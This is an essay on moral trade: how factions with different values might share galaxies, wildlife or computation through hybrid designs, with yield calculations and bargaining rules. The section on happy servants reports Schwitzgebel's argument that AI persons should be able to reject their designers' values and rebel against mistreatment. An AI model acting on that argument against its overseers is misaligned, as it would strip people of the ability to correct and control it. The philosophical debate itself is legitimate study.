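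Some people would reject even a perfect copy because it was not the real thing. Others would accept one, but a substitute still has to be better than a good division of the resources. Tomasik's curve of possible deals, which division alone could produce, includes a deal worth 80 to the welfarists and 36 to the ecologists. Suppose that replacing all wildlife with robots is also worth 80 to the welfarists, and no more, because the robots suffer a little. The replacement is better than the division if the ecologists rate it at 70, but worse if they rate it at 30.

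Substitutes are easier to find when one side doesn't care about the feature the other side opposes. Tomasik imagines a robotics company that trains its robots with an extremely effective algorithm that makes them suffer. The legislature compromises by allowing the algorithm only where the company can show an ethics committee a clear need for it. This divides the cases between the company and the robots' defenders, whereas a painless algorithm that trained the robots equally well would satisfy both sides in every case. If the painless algorithm needed 5% more computing power, the company could still train about 95% as many robots with the same computers. This solution wouldn't work if the suffering were what made the training effective.

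### Beings with several valued traits

The blissful sages combine two traits in one mind. Tomasik describes such cases by listing things that people might value, such as happiness, knowledge, complexity and paperclips, and writing each value system as a list of weights. A hedonist has the weights (1, 0, 0, 0), and someone with broader tastes might have (0.94, 0.19, 0.28, 0). The value of a change in the world is the sum of the changes in each item, each multiplied by its weight. A change of (+2, −1, +1, +4) is worth 2 to the hedonist and 1.97 to the other person, although only the latter cares about the lost knowledge.

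The weights describe what each side wants, but not the resources needed to provide several traits together. Suppose a blissful mind takes 100 units of computing power, with 80 for basic functions such as memory and perception and 20 for bliss. A wise mind takes the same 80 units, plus 20 for wisdom. A mind with both traits then takes 120 units. Resources that could support 120 minds with only one of the traits can support 100 minds with both, so each side gets 83% of what it could get from the whole stock, compared with 50% from an even split. The gain comes entirely from the 80 units that both kinds of mind need. If bliss and wisdom each took 100 units and had no functions in common, a mind with both would take 200, and each side would get only 50%.

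This calculation assumes that the traits don't interfere with each other. Suppose instead that wise minds dwell on the world's troubles and are only half as blissful as simpler ones. The relative yields are then 0.83 for wisdom and 0.42 for bliss. The hedonists would therefore do better with half the resources to themselves, unless the arrangement also included enough purely blissful minds.

Giving digital minds an extra trait takes the fewest additional resources when someone is going to create the minds anyway. Forethought considers a future in which most people care little about the welfare of digital minds but could improve it using few resources. The minority who do care could offer the majority something in return for treating those minds well. This would apply to minds that exist inside computation run for another purpose.

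One being might also satisfy other pairs of aims. Tomasik lists egoists, who want happy simulations of themselves, and "fun theorists", who want minds that explore harder and harder challenges. A simulated egoist could serve both aims if they enjoyed a challenge, but not if they wanted to lie on a beach forever.

### Features that can vary separately

These designs all require that the value systems care about different features of the same thing, and that designers can change one feature without much affecting the other. Wanting different things is not enough, since makers of paperclips and staples still compete for steel.

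| Design | What one side cares about | What the other side cares about | What could tie the two together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes with welfare instructions | How fast the frontier moves | What happens behind the frontier | Small gains in speed that consume whole star systems |
| A sculpture before computation | How matter is arranged | How much negentropy is left | Heavy friction |
| Robot wildlife | How animals look and behave | Whether animals suffer | Behavior that only a suffering animal would show |
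| Blissful sages | Bliss | Wisdom | Knowledge that makes minds unhappy |

In an example from Forethought, Annie and Bob both think spiritual worship is very important, but they worship different deities. Claudia mostly cares about the environment. The same land could serve both Annie and Claudia, because Annie cares about whom people worship and Claudia cares about the state of the land. Annie's congregation could hold its services in a forest that Claudia wants to protect. The worshippers would have to do without a large temple, and Claudia would have to accept a few paths, but both losses might be small.

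In Forethought's example, Annie and Bob both care about which deity an act of worship honors, but they favor different deities and agree that nobody can worship both at once. They could share a building and use it on different days, which would save them the cost of a second one. But if each wants people to spend as many hours as possible worshipping the right deity, every hour that goes to one deity is lost to the other. Forethought uses the example to show that people whose views look similar may have less to gain from a bargain than people whose views have little in common.

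Wildlife can fail the test in two ways. In the first, an ecologist values the chase and a welfarist objects to the pain. These are different features, but they occur together in living animals. Robots might separate them, so whether these two people can share a forest depends partly on technology. In the second, the ecologist agrees with the philosopher Ned Hettinger, whom Tomasik quotes as holding that respect for nature "includes painful killings for the purpose of life support". No technology would help here, because this ecologist values the same pain that the welfarist wants to remove.

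## Working computation that also hosts flourishing minds

An advanced civilization would probably use much of its energy and hardware for practical computation, such as designing machines, planning deliveries and proving theorems. Suppose one faction, the producers, only wants this work done, while another, like Shulman's Eudaimonians, wants minds whose lives go well. The two care about different features of the same thing, as a hybrid good requires. If the programs that did the work were also happy minds, the same computers could serve both factions.

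### Three ways a task could relate to a mind

The task a program performs might determine what, if anything, it experiences. Perhaps any program that designs bridges well must feel something like an engineer's absorption in a problem, or perhaps no such program feels anything. In either case, designers couldn't change the experience without changing the task. If the experience were good, the Eudaimonians would get happy minds without having to bargain for them. If it were bad, every extra bridge design would add suffering, and the only way to limit it would be to design fewer bridges.

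Alternatively, programs with different experiences might do the same task equally well, or nearly so. Two programs can turn the same inputs into the same outputs by different internal steps, and those steps might affect how the program feels. In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) considers emulations, which are digital copies of human brains, that work as efficiently as possible. Their owners could adjust their moods with the digital equivalent of drugs or neurosurgery. Virtual scenery might take fairly little computation, so emulations could also work in mountaintop palaces or beside blue lagoons. It would therefore be hard to tell a worker's mood from its job. Owners who wanted the highest return would choose whichever mood was most productive, but the Eudaimonians might pay them to choose a happier one.

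Finally, the happy minds might need computation of their own. If a data center devotes 95% of its processing to bridge designs and 5% to simulated people at a party, the two uses share a building but split the computation. The same is true of a single mind that works without feeling anything for 19 of every 20 hours and enjoys itself for the other. Its time off is joint production only to the extent that it improves the work, as sleep does for people.

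Many designs would fall in between. Happiness and design work could share functions such as memory, as bliss and wisdom do in the blissful sages, so only the functions they don't share would need extra computation. Whether such a design is better than splitting the resources depends on how much work it loses and how much flourishing it adds.

### A cost test for hosted minds

Suppose a cluster of computers completes 100 bridge designs a day when its programs feel nothing. Hosting happy minds takes 5% of the computation, so the cluster then completes 95. The hosted minds have 30% of the well-being that the cluster could support if it ran only happy minds. The relative yields are 0.95 and 0.30, for a total of 1.25. Splitting the cluster so that the producers still got 95 designs would give the Eudaimonians only 5% of their maximum, a sixth of what they get from the hosted minds.

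If hosting takes a fraction c of the computation and gives the Eudaimonians a relative yield of h, the total is 1 − c + h. Hosting beats a split only when h is greater than c.

| Arrangement | Work | Flourishing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that feel nothing | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Working programs that host happy minds | 0.95 | 0.30 | 1.25 |
| Happy minds on their own 5% of the computers | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
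| Happy minds that often neglect the work | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Efficient programs that suffer | 1.00 | −0.20 | 0.80 |

The test assumes that the ordinary programs feel nothing. If they are already fairly happy, a redesign deserves credit only for the improvement. Suppose their relative yield is 0.28, and making them happier raises it to 0.30 but takes 5% of the computation. The Eudaimonians would do better to leave the programs alone and take 5% of the computers for themselves. They would get 0.27 from the other 95% and 0.05 from their own share, for a total of 0.32 instead of 0.30. The redesign is worthwhile only if the ordinary programs start below about 0.26.

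The 30% is also relative to the best minds that designers could build for their own sake. Suppose they discovered a form of bliss that produced 1,000 times as much well-being from the same computation but left the minds unable to work. The hosted minds would feel the same as before, but their relative yield would fall from 0.3 to 0.0003, and a split would then be better.

### Which programs could be conscious

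Functionalists think that a mind depends on how a system works, not on what it is made of, so silicon could support one as well as neurons do. Bales (2024) points out in *Against Willing Servitude* that prominent theories trace consciousness to information-processing capacities that, for all anyone knows, future AIs could have.

Functionalism doesn't settle whether designers could choose a program's experience. If only inputs and outputs matter, every program that does the same task has the same experience. If the internal steps matter too, designers have a choice. Global workspace theory, for example, ties consciousness to broadcasting information throughout a system. Adding such broadcasting to a bridge-design program might turn it from a program that feels nothing into a conscious one, while slowing it only slightly.

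Others think that only living things can have minds that matter morally. In *Designing People to Serve*, Petersen examines Steve Torrance's view that only "organic" creatures could be persons. Petersen finds three meanings of "organic" in Torrance's argument and replies to each. If it means carbon-based, a laboratory could build a person from synthetic DNA. If it means able to organize and maintain itself, a Roomba vacuum cleaner can already do this in a rudimentary way, by avoiding stairs and returning to its power source. If it means having a purpose that no outside designer supplied, then humans would not be people if God had designed them.

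These replies support the claim that some artificial beings could be persons, but not that software in an ordinary data center could be. If such software couldn't be, hosting would take 5% of the computation and yield nothing, for a total of 0.95. Eudaimonians who believed this should ask for a split and use their share to support living beings. Integrated information theory, by contrast, makes consciousness depend on a machine's physical wiring. The same program might be conscious on one kind of chip and not on another, so the Eudaimonians would need to bargain over the hardware.

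Illusionists accept that people have pains, moods and wants, but they think the private, indescribable quality these states seem to have is an illusion. If a program had a state that did everything pleasure does in a human, they would see no further question about whether the program really felt pleasure. But programs could have many states that did only some of what pleasure does. The Eudaimonians would have to decide which of these they cared about, and the hosted minds' relative yield might have no single correct value.

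### What makes a working life go well

Even if the programs are conscious, their relative yield depends on what counts as a good life. Suppose a mind designs bridges without a break, wants nothing else, is mildly cheerful and never meets anyone. A hedonist might put its relative yield at 0.30. Someone who thinks well-being means getting what you want might put it at 0.90, because the mind gets nearly everything it wants. Someone who values friendship and self-direction might put it at 0.03. Adding a work yield of 0.95 gives totals of 1.25, 1.85 and 0.98.

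Of these, preferences take the fewest extra resources to satisfy, since the work itself can satisfy them. Petersen suggests that designers could make people who get the same rush from the look and smell of clean laundry that humans get from a fine meal. The arrangement would take more resources if the work ran out. Petersen thinks that if nudity became fashionable, people would owe the launderers some unnecessarily dirty clothes. Washing those clothes would produce nothing the producers wanted, so that part of the arrangement would split resources between the two groups instead of using the same resources for both.

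Objective goods, such as knowledge and friendship, are harder to combine with repetitive work. A talk on Aristotle published by Technology and Society explains that *eudaimonia*, which he considered the goal of every human life, means flourishing, not just feeling happy. A cheerful mind that never learned anything or made a friend would fall short of it. Other kinds of work might supply these goods. A research team, for example, already needs knowledge and colleagues, so a mind working in one might flourish with few extra resources.

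Theories of welfare may also diverge further as technology improves. Forethought notes that people who disagree about well-being can agree today on improvements such as better health. But a life optimized for pleasure might become a uniform state of bliss with hardly any preferences left to satisfy. Such minds would be useless to the producers, who might find minds with strong preferences about bridges very useful.

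### Whether competition would remove the minds

A hosted mind might also lose out to more efficient programs. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, describes two ways this could happen. In the first, people upload their minds to computers and begin to outsource mental functions. An upload might rent a module for arithmetic, then one for language, and eventually one for decisions about its own life. Uploads that kept doing these things for themselves would be less efficient, and competitors would replace them. The result could be a rich and complex society in which nobody was conscious. In the second, the workers stay conscious but lose humor, love, play and everything else they once enjoyed for its own sake, and spend their lives making tiny improvements to some measure of output.

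Bostrom aims only to undermine confidence that evolution will keep producing things people value, and does not predict either outcome. Humans have fewer children than they could support because their desires evolved in different conditions. Uploads could copy themselves almost instantly, and their population might double in days. Unless something limited their numbers, they would multiply until average income barely covered subsistence, leaving little for anything unproductive.

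Even a small handicap would matter at that speed. Suppose equal numbers of mindless programs and hosted minds compete freely, with the mindless programs doubling every week and the hosted minds growing 5% more slowly. The mindless programs would outnumber the hosted minds by 6 to 1 after a year and by about 8,000 to 1 after five. A relative yield total of 1.25 would not protect the hosted minds, because competition selects only for the work done.

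Competition would preserve happiness if happy workers were more productive. In the 2014 excerpt, Bostrom considers evidence from humans, who rate their happiness at an average of 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4 in worldwide surveys. But moods that helped hunter-gatherers on the savanna may not help uploads in an office. Humans may even be more cheerful than efficiency requires, if cheerfulness evolved partly to show other people that one was healthy and popular. Bostrom thinks nobody knows whether the most productive mood for most jobs would be joyful eagerness or an anxious fixation on avoiding mistakes.

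Minds might also keep valued traits such as humor or music to advertise abilities that are hard to see, much as peacocks grow extravagant tails because only fit birds can sustain them. Bostrom gives three reasons for doubt. Many displays evolved to attract mates, and uploads could reproduce without attracting mates. An auditor could verify an upload's abilities with fewer resources than the upload would need to demonstrate them in song. And some displays have little value in themselves, such as the ceremonies at which Kwakiutl chiefs competed by destroying their own wealth.

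Millidge is more hopeful in *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, a talk from December 2025. Millidge thinks AIs that compete with one another might develop traits similar to human values, and for the same reasons. Human values also emerged from harsh competition. Affection helps allies cooperate, play and curiosity help animals learn, and anger leads them to punish cheats. Competition can also leave many kinds alive. Plankton compete fiercely in water that is much the same everywhere, yet many species survive because when one becomes very common, others evolve to counter it.

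Millidge lists conditions for this. The agents need roughly equal power, gains from cooperating, memories of one another's conduct and ways to communicate. They must also be able to cheat, because many values exist to prevent cheating. Finally, working out in each case whether cooperation benefits them must take too much computation, so that they rely on general rules such as a ban on stealing. AIs might not meet the last two conditions. If they could read each other's thoughts, they would not need values that guard against deception. If they could calculate the best moment to betray an ally, they might still cooperate, but without anything like a moral code.

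Commenters on the talk questioned whether such traits would be worth having. One distinguished caring about a friend for the friend's own sake from cooperating because it is advantageous, and thought only the first was real friendship. Another compared AI coalitions to corporations, which have reputations and keep agreements but don't matter for their own sake. Someone defending the talk conceded that competition can produce goodness but doesn't always. Plankton show that competition can preserve variety, but not that it preserves experience. Humans are better evidence, since they are conscious and evolved under competition, but that outcome may depend on features of brains that software could do without.

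To offset any competitive advantage of mindless work, Bostrom proposes taxing outsourcing and subsidizing minds that keep consciousness and enjoyment. In the cluster example, a 5% tax on the output of mindless programs would leave them with 95 designs a day, the same as the hosted minds. A single country with such a tax would fall behind countries without one, so Bostrom thinks the policy would need what he calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the top. It could be a world government, an alliance or even a moral code that everyone enforced.

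Mindless programs could also be good for the Eudaimonians. Bostrom points out that robots without feelings might produce enough extra wealth to leave more for conscious beings, even if their share of the total fell. This would divide resources between mindless workers and conscious beings, instead of using the same computation for work and flourishing. Dividing them would be better wherever the output lost by giving the workers minds outweighed the flourishing gained.

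### Paying for algorithms that don't suffer

If the most efficient programs suffer, some factions may care more about removing that suffering than about adding happy minds. Tomasik compares the suffering to pollution. People who live near a factory can pay it to install a filter if the filter is worth more to them than it costs the factory. Under his proposal, negative utilitarians, who give priority to reducing suffering, would similarly give up stars and planets in exchange for the use of painless algorithms.

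Suppose the negative utilitarians own 10% of all galaxies, and the painless algorithms lower other factions' output by 5%. To produce as much as before, the other factions would need 94.7% of the galaxies instead of 90%. The negative utilitarians could therefore end the suffering everywhere by giving up slightly less than half of their galaxies. If the algorithms lowered output by 10%, the negative utilitarians would have to give up all of their galaxies. If the loss were larger still, they would have to choose the programs where each galaxy they gave up prevented the most suffering.

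The deal serves two value systems with the same computation, even if it makes nobody happy. In the cost test, it changes the yields from 1.00 and −0.20 to 0.95 and 0, which raises the total from 0.80 to 0.95, still below 1. Using 5% of the computers for happy minds instead, and leaving the other programs in pain, would yield 0.95 and −0.14, a total of 0.81.

The buyers would need to know that the sellers would otherwise have used painful algorithms, much as Victoria needed to know that Paul wouldn't have given up meat anyway. They would also have to check that the sellers kept the bargain. Tomasik imagines a congress at the center of the Virgo Supercluster, which is 110 million light-years across. Delegates from its edge would take 55 million years to arrive, and news of their decisions would take just as long to get back. Each faction could send inspectors, but the inhabitants of a distant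 galaxy might destroy them. Tomasik thinks keeping every faction strong enough in each galaxy to watch the others there might work better.

### The dispute over happy servants

Some philosophers think it would be wrong to create minds that enjoy serving others, however happy they were. Petersen defends the practice by imagining a Person-o-Matic, a machine that makes people to order. One button makes an ordinary human from synthetic DNA, which Petersen argues is no worse than existing fertility treatments. Other buttons make people with an unusually strong love of mathematics, or of helping others. Natural selection could one day produce such people, and nobody would then think it wrong to give birth to one. The most controversial buttons make people who love doing laundry. Petersen sees no reason why they should be less free than the mathematicians, since both start life with strong desires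 they did not choose. If they reasoned their way out of that desire, it would be wrong to make them continue.

Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, objects that AIs designed to be happy servants may lack self-respect. His example is Klara, the narrator of a Kazuo Ishiguro novel, who was designed to want nothing more than to serve the child who owns her. Klara is content, but she doesn't see that she matters as much as the child does. Schwitzgebel argues that it would be odd if people ought to recognize everyone's moral worth except their own. He concludes that an AI with humanlike moral standing should be able to reject its designers' values, and to rebel if they treat it badly enough. He concedes that classical utilitarians would probably disagree, because a world full of delighted servants would contain a lot of pleasure and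 very little suffering.

Bales makes the case for servitude as strong as possible by imagining AI servants who are joyful, free to leave and never asked to do anything immoral. He still thinks creating them would impair their autonomy, because all their goals would derive from other people's desires, like those of a wife who always wears the clothes her husband prefers and invites only the guests he wants. Their creators would also have chosen the servants' desires for the creators' own benefit.

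Bales and Petersen disagree mainly about whether a mind's history affects its autonomy. In an example Bales takes from the philosopher Alfred Mele, a dean hypnotizes Beth, a relaxed graduate student, to make her as industrious as her colleague Ann. The two women now think alike in the relevant ways, but only Ann seems autonomous. Petersen would say that hypnosis overrides desires Beth already had, whereas a new mind has none to override. Bales's servants also begin life wanting to serve, so the example supports his claim that history matters but doesn't show that theirs is bad.

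Pruss (2026) objects to making AI persons at all. He holds that making a person for any purpose treats that person as a mere means, even if the purpose is for the person to live a free life. This would rule out the minds that the Eudaimonians wanted to create for their own sake, so it gives no reason to prefer a split to hosting. Petersen answers such objections by arguing that people use each other as means all the time, and that this is permissible when they also respect each other's ends. The launderers pursue their own ends by doing the laundry. Bales takes a middle position. He suspects that a created being can be autonomous if its creators choose its goals with its flourishing in mind and leave it free to decide how to pursue them. A hosted mind would be a hard case, because its creators would want both its flourishing and its work.

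Petersen also asks who the victim would be. If the makers had pressed the button for a sculptor, a different person would have existed, so the launderer has not missed a better life. Schwitzgebel replies with the case of a couple who have a child on the condition that they will painlessly kill it at age nine. The child might prefer nine happy years to none, but the parents still act wrongly. The case is good evidence that an act can be wrong even if its victim would otherwise never have existed. It is weaker evidence against happy servants, since nobody has to kill them. Petersen admits that he sometimes can't shake the feeling that there is "something ethically fishy here", but he distrusts such feelings because people have often had them about those who were merely different.

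The producers and the Eudaimonians could answer part of the objection by letting the minds quit. Schwitzgebel describes a custodian named Cam, who has a degree and has cleaned up a university cafeteria since the 1980s because he likes the job. A robot that chose a similar life after a chance to explore others would not lack self-respect. Suppose a tenth of the hosted minds quit, and the computation they used now gives them lives as good as dedicated computation could provide. The producers' relative yield falls from 0.95 to 0.86, the Eudaimonians' rises from 0.30 to 0.37, and the total is about 1.23. The computation used by minds that quit serves only the Eudaimonians instead of both groups, so if every mind quit, the total would fall to 1.

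### What evidence could show that the minds flourish

The minds' own reports would be weak evidence that they are flourishing. Forethought warns that designers could create digital minds that never complain about servitude and truly enjoy it, even if it is bad for them. Past victims of injustice often won better treatment by protesting, but these minds would have no wish to protest. Their reports would be stronger evidence if designers had not trained them to sound cheerful, and if similar minds in worse conditions reported misery.

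Inspectors could also watch what the minds chose. Bostrom suggests an escape hatch that would let emulations choose death if life became worse than nothing. If few of them used it, that would be some evidence that their lives were worth living. Bales's servants could also leave at any time, but their staying would be poor evidence because they are designed never to want to leave. Choices are better evidence when designers have not determined them in advance, which is one reason to give new minds the long period of exploration that Schwitzgebel recommends.

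A third source of evidence is the program itself. Millidge expects that AIs may be able to read each other's source code and internal representations. Inspectors with the same access could look for states that function as pleasure and pain do in humans, for example by making the program seek some situations and avoid others. They could then check whether these states differ between two programs that do the same work. An illusionist might need little more evidence than this. A functionalist would also need the right theory of which states are conscious, and someone who thinks only living things can feel would remain unconvinced. Friendship, knowledge and self-direction might be easier to check, although even these may have no value without consciousness.

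Schwitzgebel doesn't expect anyone to work out within twenty years what gives a being moral standing or how to detect it in an AI, and thinks even a century is optimistic. This uncertainty affects the comparison between hosting and splitting the computers only if the Eudaimonians would otherwise use their share to support living people. Suppose there is a 40% chance that any software can be conscious. If the Eudaimonians would otherwise use their share for digital minds, the doubt applies equally to those minds and to the hosted ones, so the relative yield of hosting is still 0.30. If they would otherwise support living people, the expected yield of hosting falls to 0.12 and the total to 1.07. In that case, hosting would be worse than a split if the chance were below about 17%.

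Given this uncertainty, Schwitzgebel argues for a stricter rule. He says designers should not make an AI safe and aligned, in the sense that it always serves human interests and goals, unless they know that it lacks humanlike moral standing. This would rule out willing servants until better tests for moral standing existed, except perhaps in an emergency such as a threat to all of humanity. The Eudaimonians would lose little by waiting for the tests if nobody else took the resources first. By Ord's figures, a century's delay would lose only about 400 of the 20 billion reachable galaxies.

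## How large the gain can be and how it is divided

The data center that hosted happy minds had a relative yield total of 1.25. A better design might raise the total, but the total for two value systems can't exceed 2, because neither can get more than it would from the best possible use of the resources. The total for a pair of plant species can exceed 2.

In its essay on moral public goods, Forethought imagines two people with linear value systems who each control a galaxy. One cares about pleasure and the other about freedom. The first could make their society freer without losing much pleasure, and the second could make theirs more pleasant without losing much freedom. Even if both got 99.999% of the possible value from both galaxies, each would have only about twice what their own galaxy could provide. A hundredfold gain would require a hybrid use of resources that was nearly optimal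 for 100 value systems at once, which Forethought doesn't expect to exist in most cases.

### Ceilings for equal and unequal shares

The doubling assumes that the two people start with equal shares. Without trade, someone with a linear value system and a share p of the resources has a relative yield of p. The highest possible yield is 1, so trade can multiply that person's value by at most 1/p. Someone with half the resources can at most double their value, someone with 10% can multiply it by ten, and someone with 90% can increase it by only about 11%.

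There is also a limit on how much all the parties can gain together. Suppose party 1 holds a share p₁ and gets a relative yield of r₁ from a hybrid, so that its value grows by a factor of r₁/p₁, and likewise for the others. If each party's growth counts in proportion to its share, the average is:

p₁(r₁/p₁) + p₂(r₂/p₂) + … = r₁ + r₂ + …

The right-hand side is the relative yield total, so a total of 1.4 means that the parties' value grows by a factor of 1.4 on average, weighted by what they started with. However unequal their shares, this average can be at most 2 for two parties and 100 for 100 parties.

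A hybrid for many parties can be mediocre by everyone's standards and still be much better than a split. If 100 equal parties shared a design that gave each of them only 20% of its best, each would have 20 times the 1% it would get from a split. But each extra value system usually takes extra resources. In the earlier example of the blissful sages, a mind needed 80 units of computing power for basic functions and 20 for each valued trait. A mind with 100 valued traits would need 2,080 units, against 100 for a mind with one. Each of the 100 groups would get 4.8% of its best, or 4.8 times what it would get from a split. Adding more groups and traits could never raise the gain to 5 times, because every trait takes a fifth of the computing power of a single-trait mind. Forethought expects larger gains when many groups put resources into something they all value a little, because they don't have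 to fit their different favorites into one design.

### What a small minority can buy

Small groups have the most room to gain. Suppose a majority holds 99% of all galaxies and wants computation, while a minority holds 1% and cares about the welfare of the digital minds that do the computing. A kinder design would reduce the value the majority gets from a galaxy by 0.5% and would give the minority 20% of what it could get from that galaxy. If they use this design everywhere, including in the minority's own galaxies, the majority rises from 99% to 99.5% of its best possible outcome, and the minority rises from 1% to 20%.

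The minority gives the majority its 1% of the galaxies. In exchange, the majority gives up half a percent of its value everywhere, which is less than it gains from the extra galaxies. The relative yield total is only 1.195, lower than for the hosted minds, but the minority has 20 times as much value as before.

If the design gave the majority 1.5% less than its favorite use does, using it everywhere would leave the majority with 98.5% instead of 99%, and it would refuse. The two groups could still use the design in two thirds of the galaxies and leave the rest to the majority's favorite use. The majority would then keep its 99%, and the minority would have 13.3%. The table compares these designs with the earlier hybrid, here giving the minority 80% and the majority 60%.

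| Design | Total for the design | Where they use it | Majority gets | Minority gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (split) | 1.0 | Nowhere | 99% | 1% |
| Costs the majority 0.5%, gives the minority 20% | 1.195 | Everywhere | 99.5% | 20% |
| Costs the majority 1.5%, gives the minority 20% | 1.185 | Two thirds of galaxies | 99% | 13.3% |
| Costs the majority 40%, gives the minority 80% | 1.4 | 2.5% of galaxies | 99% | 2% |

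The last design has the highest total but benefits the minority least. A group without the resources to have a design used everywhere should compare designs by how much it gains for each unit of value the majority loses. That ratio is about 13 in the third row and 2 in the fourth.

All of this assumes that the minority controls its 1%. Forethought's essay on convergence warns that under majority rule, the majority could ban things that a minority values highly, even if the majority doesn't especially value them itself. If the majority could also vote to take the minority's galaxies, it would have 100% without any deal. The minority would then have nothing to offer and could only hope for kindness.

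### Why a total above 1 is enough

Suppose A and B have linear value systems, want the same resources and see no value in each other's favorite uses. A hybrid has a relative yield of a for A and b for B, and R is the sum of the two. If R is above 1, then for every split in which both sides hold something, some plan using the hybrid leaves both better off. No such plan exists for any split if R is 1 or less.

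To see why, suppose they use the hybrid on a fraction h of the resources and divide the rest between their favorite uses. The divided part adds 1 − h to the relative yield total, and the hybrid part adds hR. The total is therefore:

1 − h + hR = 1 + h(R − 1)

If R is 1 or less, the total can't exceed 1, whatever h is. Every split totals exactly 1, so any plan that gives A more than a split does must give B less.

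If R is above 1, the total exceeds 1 whenever h is above zero. Suppose A starts with a share s and B with the remaining 1 − s, both above zero. Both sides gain if each gets its original share plus half of the increase, so that A gets s + h(R − 1)/2 and B gets 1 − s + h(R − 1)/2. The hybrid already provides ha to A and hb to B, and what they still need adds up to 1 − h, which is exactly the amount left to divide. Because both original shares are above zero, neither side's remaining need is negative when h is small enough, so this division is feasible.

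The proof shows that a good plan exists, but there are usually many, and the two sides will disagree about which is best. Suppose A holds 10% of the resources, B holds 90%, and the hybrid gives A 80% and B 60%. They use the hybrid on part of the resources and leave the rest to B. If the hybrid covers an eighth of the resources, A still gets 10% and B rises to 95%. If it covers a quarter, A doubles to 20% and B stays at 90%. Any share between an eighth and a quarter leaves both better off than they were at the start.

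### The no-deal point and Nash's rule

Where the parties to a moral trade settle depends partly on the default, which is what would happen without the trade. Ord calls the amount by which an option beats the default, on one party's view, that party's "moral surplus". A party will refuse even an efficient option if it considers that option worse than the default. Ord adds that the parties could lose much of the possible surplus by negotiating badly.

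Side payments can help when a project serves one side better than the other. In Ord's example of the two people who would get more done together than apart but who each prefer their own project, the one whose project they choose could redirect some charitable donations to a charity the other prefers. The galaxies that A and B reserve for B's favorite use compensate B in the same way.

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed that parties choose the deal that makes the product of their gains largest. Each party's gain is what the deal gives it minus what it would get without one. Under this rule, the hybrid in the example of A and B would cover three sixteenths of the stock. A would rise from 10% to 15% and B from 90% to 92.5%, so each would get half of its largest possible gain.

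In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, a study of compromise between civilizations too far apart to communicate, Treutlein (2023) reviews the reasons for using this rule. The rule never leaves anyone worse off than without a deal, and it selects a deal that can't be improved for one side without making another worse off. Like relative yield, it needs no common unit, because rescaling one side's numbers changes every product by the same factor.

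Models of haggling also give the rule some support. Suppose two parties take turns making offers, and after each refusal there is a small chance that talks collapse for good. As that chance approaches zero, the deal that rational parties would reach approaches the one Nash's rule selects. An impatient party has less bargaining power, and a version of the rule allows for this by raising each party's gain to a different exponent.

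Choosing the compromise with the highest total score can leave someone worse off than no compromise, though it would be simpler. In one of Treutlein's examples, two players would both get 0 without a compromise. Treutlein rescales their scores to have equal variance, a common way of giving people an equal say, and finds the outcome with the highest sum. In the original units, that outcome gives one player 3 and the other −1, so the second player would have no reason to take part.

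### How power sets the terms

Tomasik applies Nash's rule to the deep ecologists and animal welfarists, using the curve given earlier, D = 100 − A²/100. This time the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning the race and the welfarists have 20%, so a fight is worth 80 to the ecologists and 20 to the welfarists. The welfarists could accept anything above 20, and the ecologists could let them have up to 44.7 before preferring to fight. The product to maximize is:

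(A − 20)(D − 80) = (A − 20)(20 − A²/100)

It peaks where A is 33.3 and D is 88.9. The welfarists gain about 13 points and the ecologists about 9, but the ecologists still end up with far more than the welfarists, because they would have had far more without a deal.

A well-known alternative, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. Here it would give the welfarists 33.5 and the ecologists 88.8, almost the same as under Nash's rule. The no-deal point affects the division much more than the choice of rule does. If the welfarists had a 30% chance of winning, Nash's rule would give them 43 and the ecologists 81.

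Tomasik accepts that compromise weighted by power amounts to "might makes right", and sees no way around it. The movement to reduce wild-animal suffering is small but could grow, so he wouldn't settle early for too little. He compares this to startup founders deciding whether to sell, who may get a better or a worse price if they wait. Groupon turned down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010, and by 2012 the stock market valued the company at less than that.

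### The staple maker's extra leverage

Being able to make a hybrid also gives a party bargaining power. Suppose Tomasik's paperclip maker is twice as powerful as the staple maker. If no design served both, the natural compromise would be to give two thirds of the resources to paperclips and one third to staples. But if staples can be made with room for paperclips inside, the staple maker can offer to put paperclips in its staples in return for more than a third of the resources.

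The size of the gain depends on the design. With the earlier design, which had relative yields of 1 for staples and 0.5 for paperclips, each extra 1% of resources that goes to staples lowers the paperclip maker's result by only 0.5% of its best. The paperclip maker does better than its original 67% as long as the staple maker takes less than two thirds of the resources. Nash's rule would give the staple maker half the resources. The staple maker would rise from 33% of its best to 50%, and the paperclip maker would rise from 67% to 75%, even though it would control a smaller share of the resources than its power would suggest.

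The staple maker has this leverage only because it wouldn't otherwise add the paperclips. If it were going to add them anyway, the paperclip maker would have 83% without a deal and no reason to give up resources. The staple maker therefore has a reason to exaggerate its reluctance, or even to choose a staple with no room inside so that it can demand resources for changing back. Treutlein notes that the line between fair trade and extortion depends on which outcome counts as the default.

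### Deals with more than two parties

With three or more parties, some can make a deal without the rest. In another of Treutlein's examples, three parties would each get 3 on their own. Two of them could get 5 each by helping each other, leaving the third at 3. The third would benefit a lot from their help but can do little for them in return. Nash's rule, applied to all three, gives the two partners 4.33 each and the third 5.67, so the partners would do better to leave the third out. A hybrid meant to serve 100 groups could lose members in the same way if some groups made the design much more expensive and had little to offer.

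The group left out can also end up worse off than if nobody had made a deal, so the proof that both sides can gain from a hybrid does not extend to bystanders. Treutlein gives a case where three parties acting separately get 5, 5 and 15. The third gets so much because it happens to benefit from what the other two are doing. If those two switch to a goal they share, they get 8 each, but the third drops to 5. No arrangement gives the first two 8 each and the third 15.

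### Threats

A party that refuses to use a shared design can deprive its partner only of the gain from the deal. If the staple maker won't fill its staples, the paperclip maker still has its 67%. Threats to produce something the other side abhors are more dangerous, because they can leave that side worse off than it would have been without a deal.

Diffractor gives an example in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*. You discover a way to hurt someone that makes no difference to you, but that your victim would pay $1,000 to avoid. If talks fail and you use it, you get nothing and your victim loses $1,000, so avoiding that outcome is a joint gain of $1,000. A rule that splits gains equally relative to that outcome makes your victim pay you $500, although you have produced nothing. Everyone who bargains under such a rule has an incentive to invent nastier threats.

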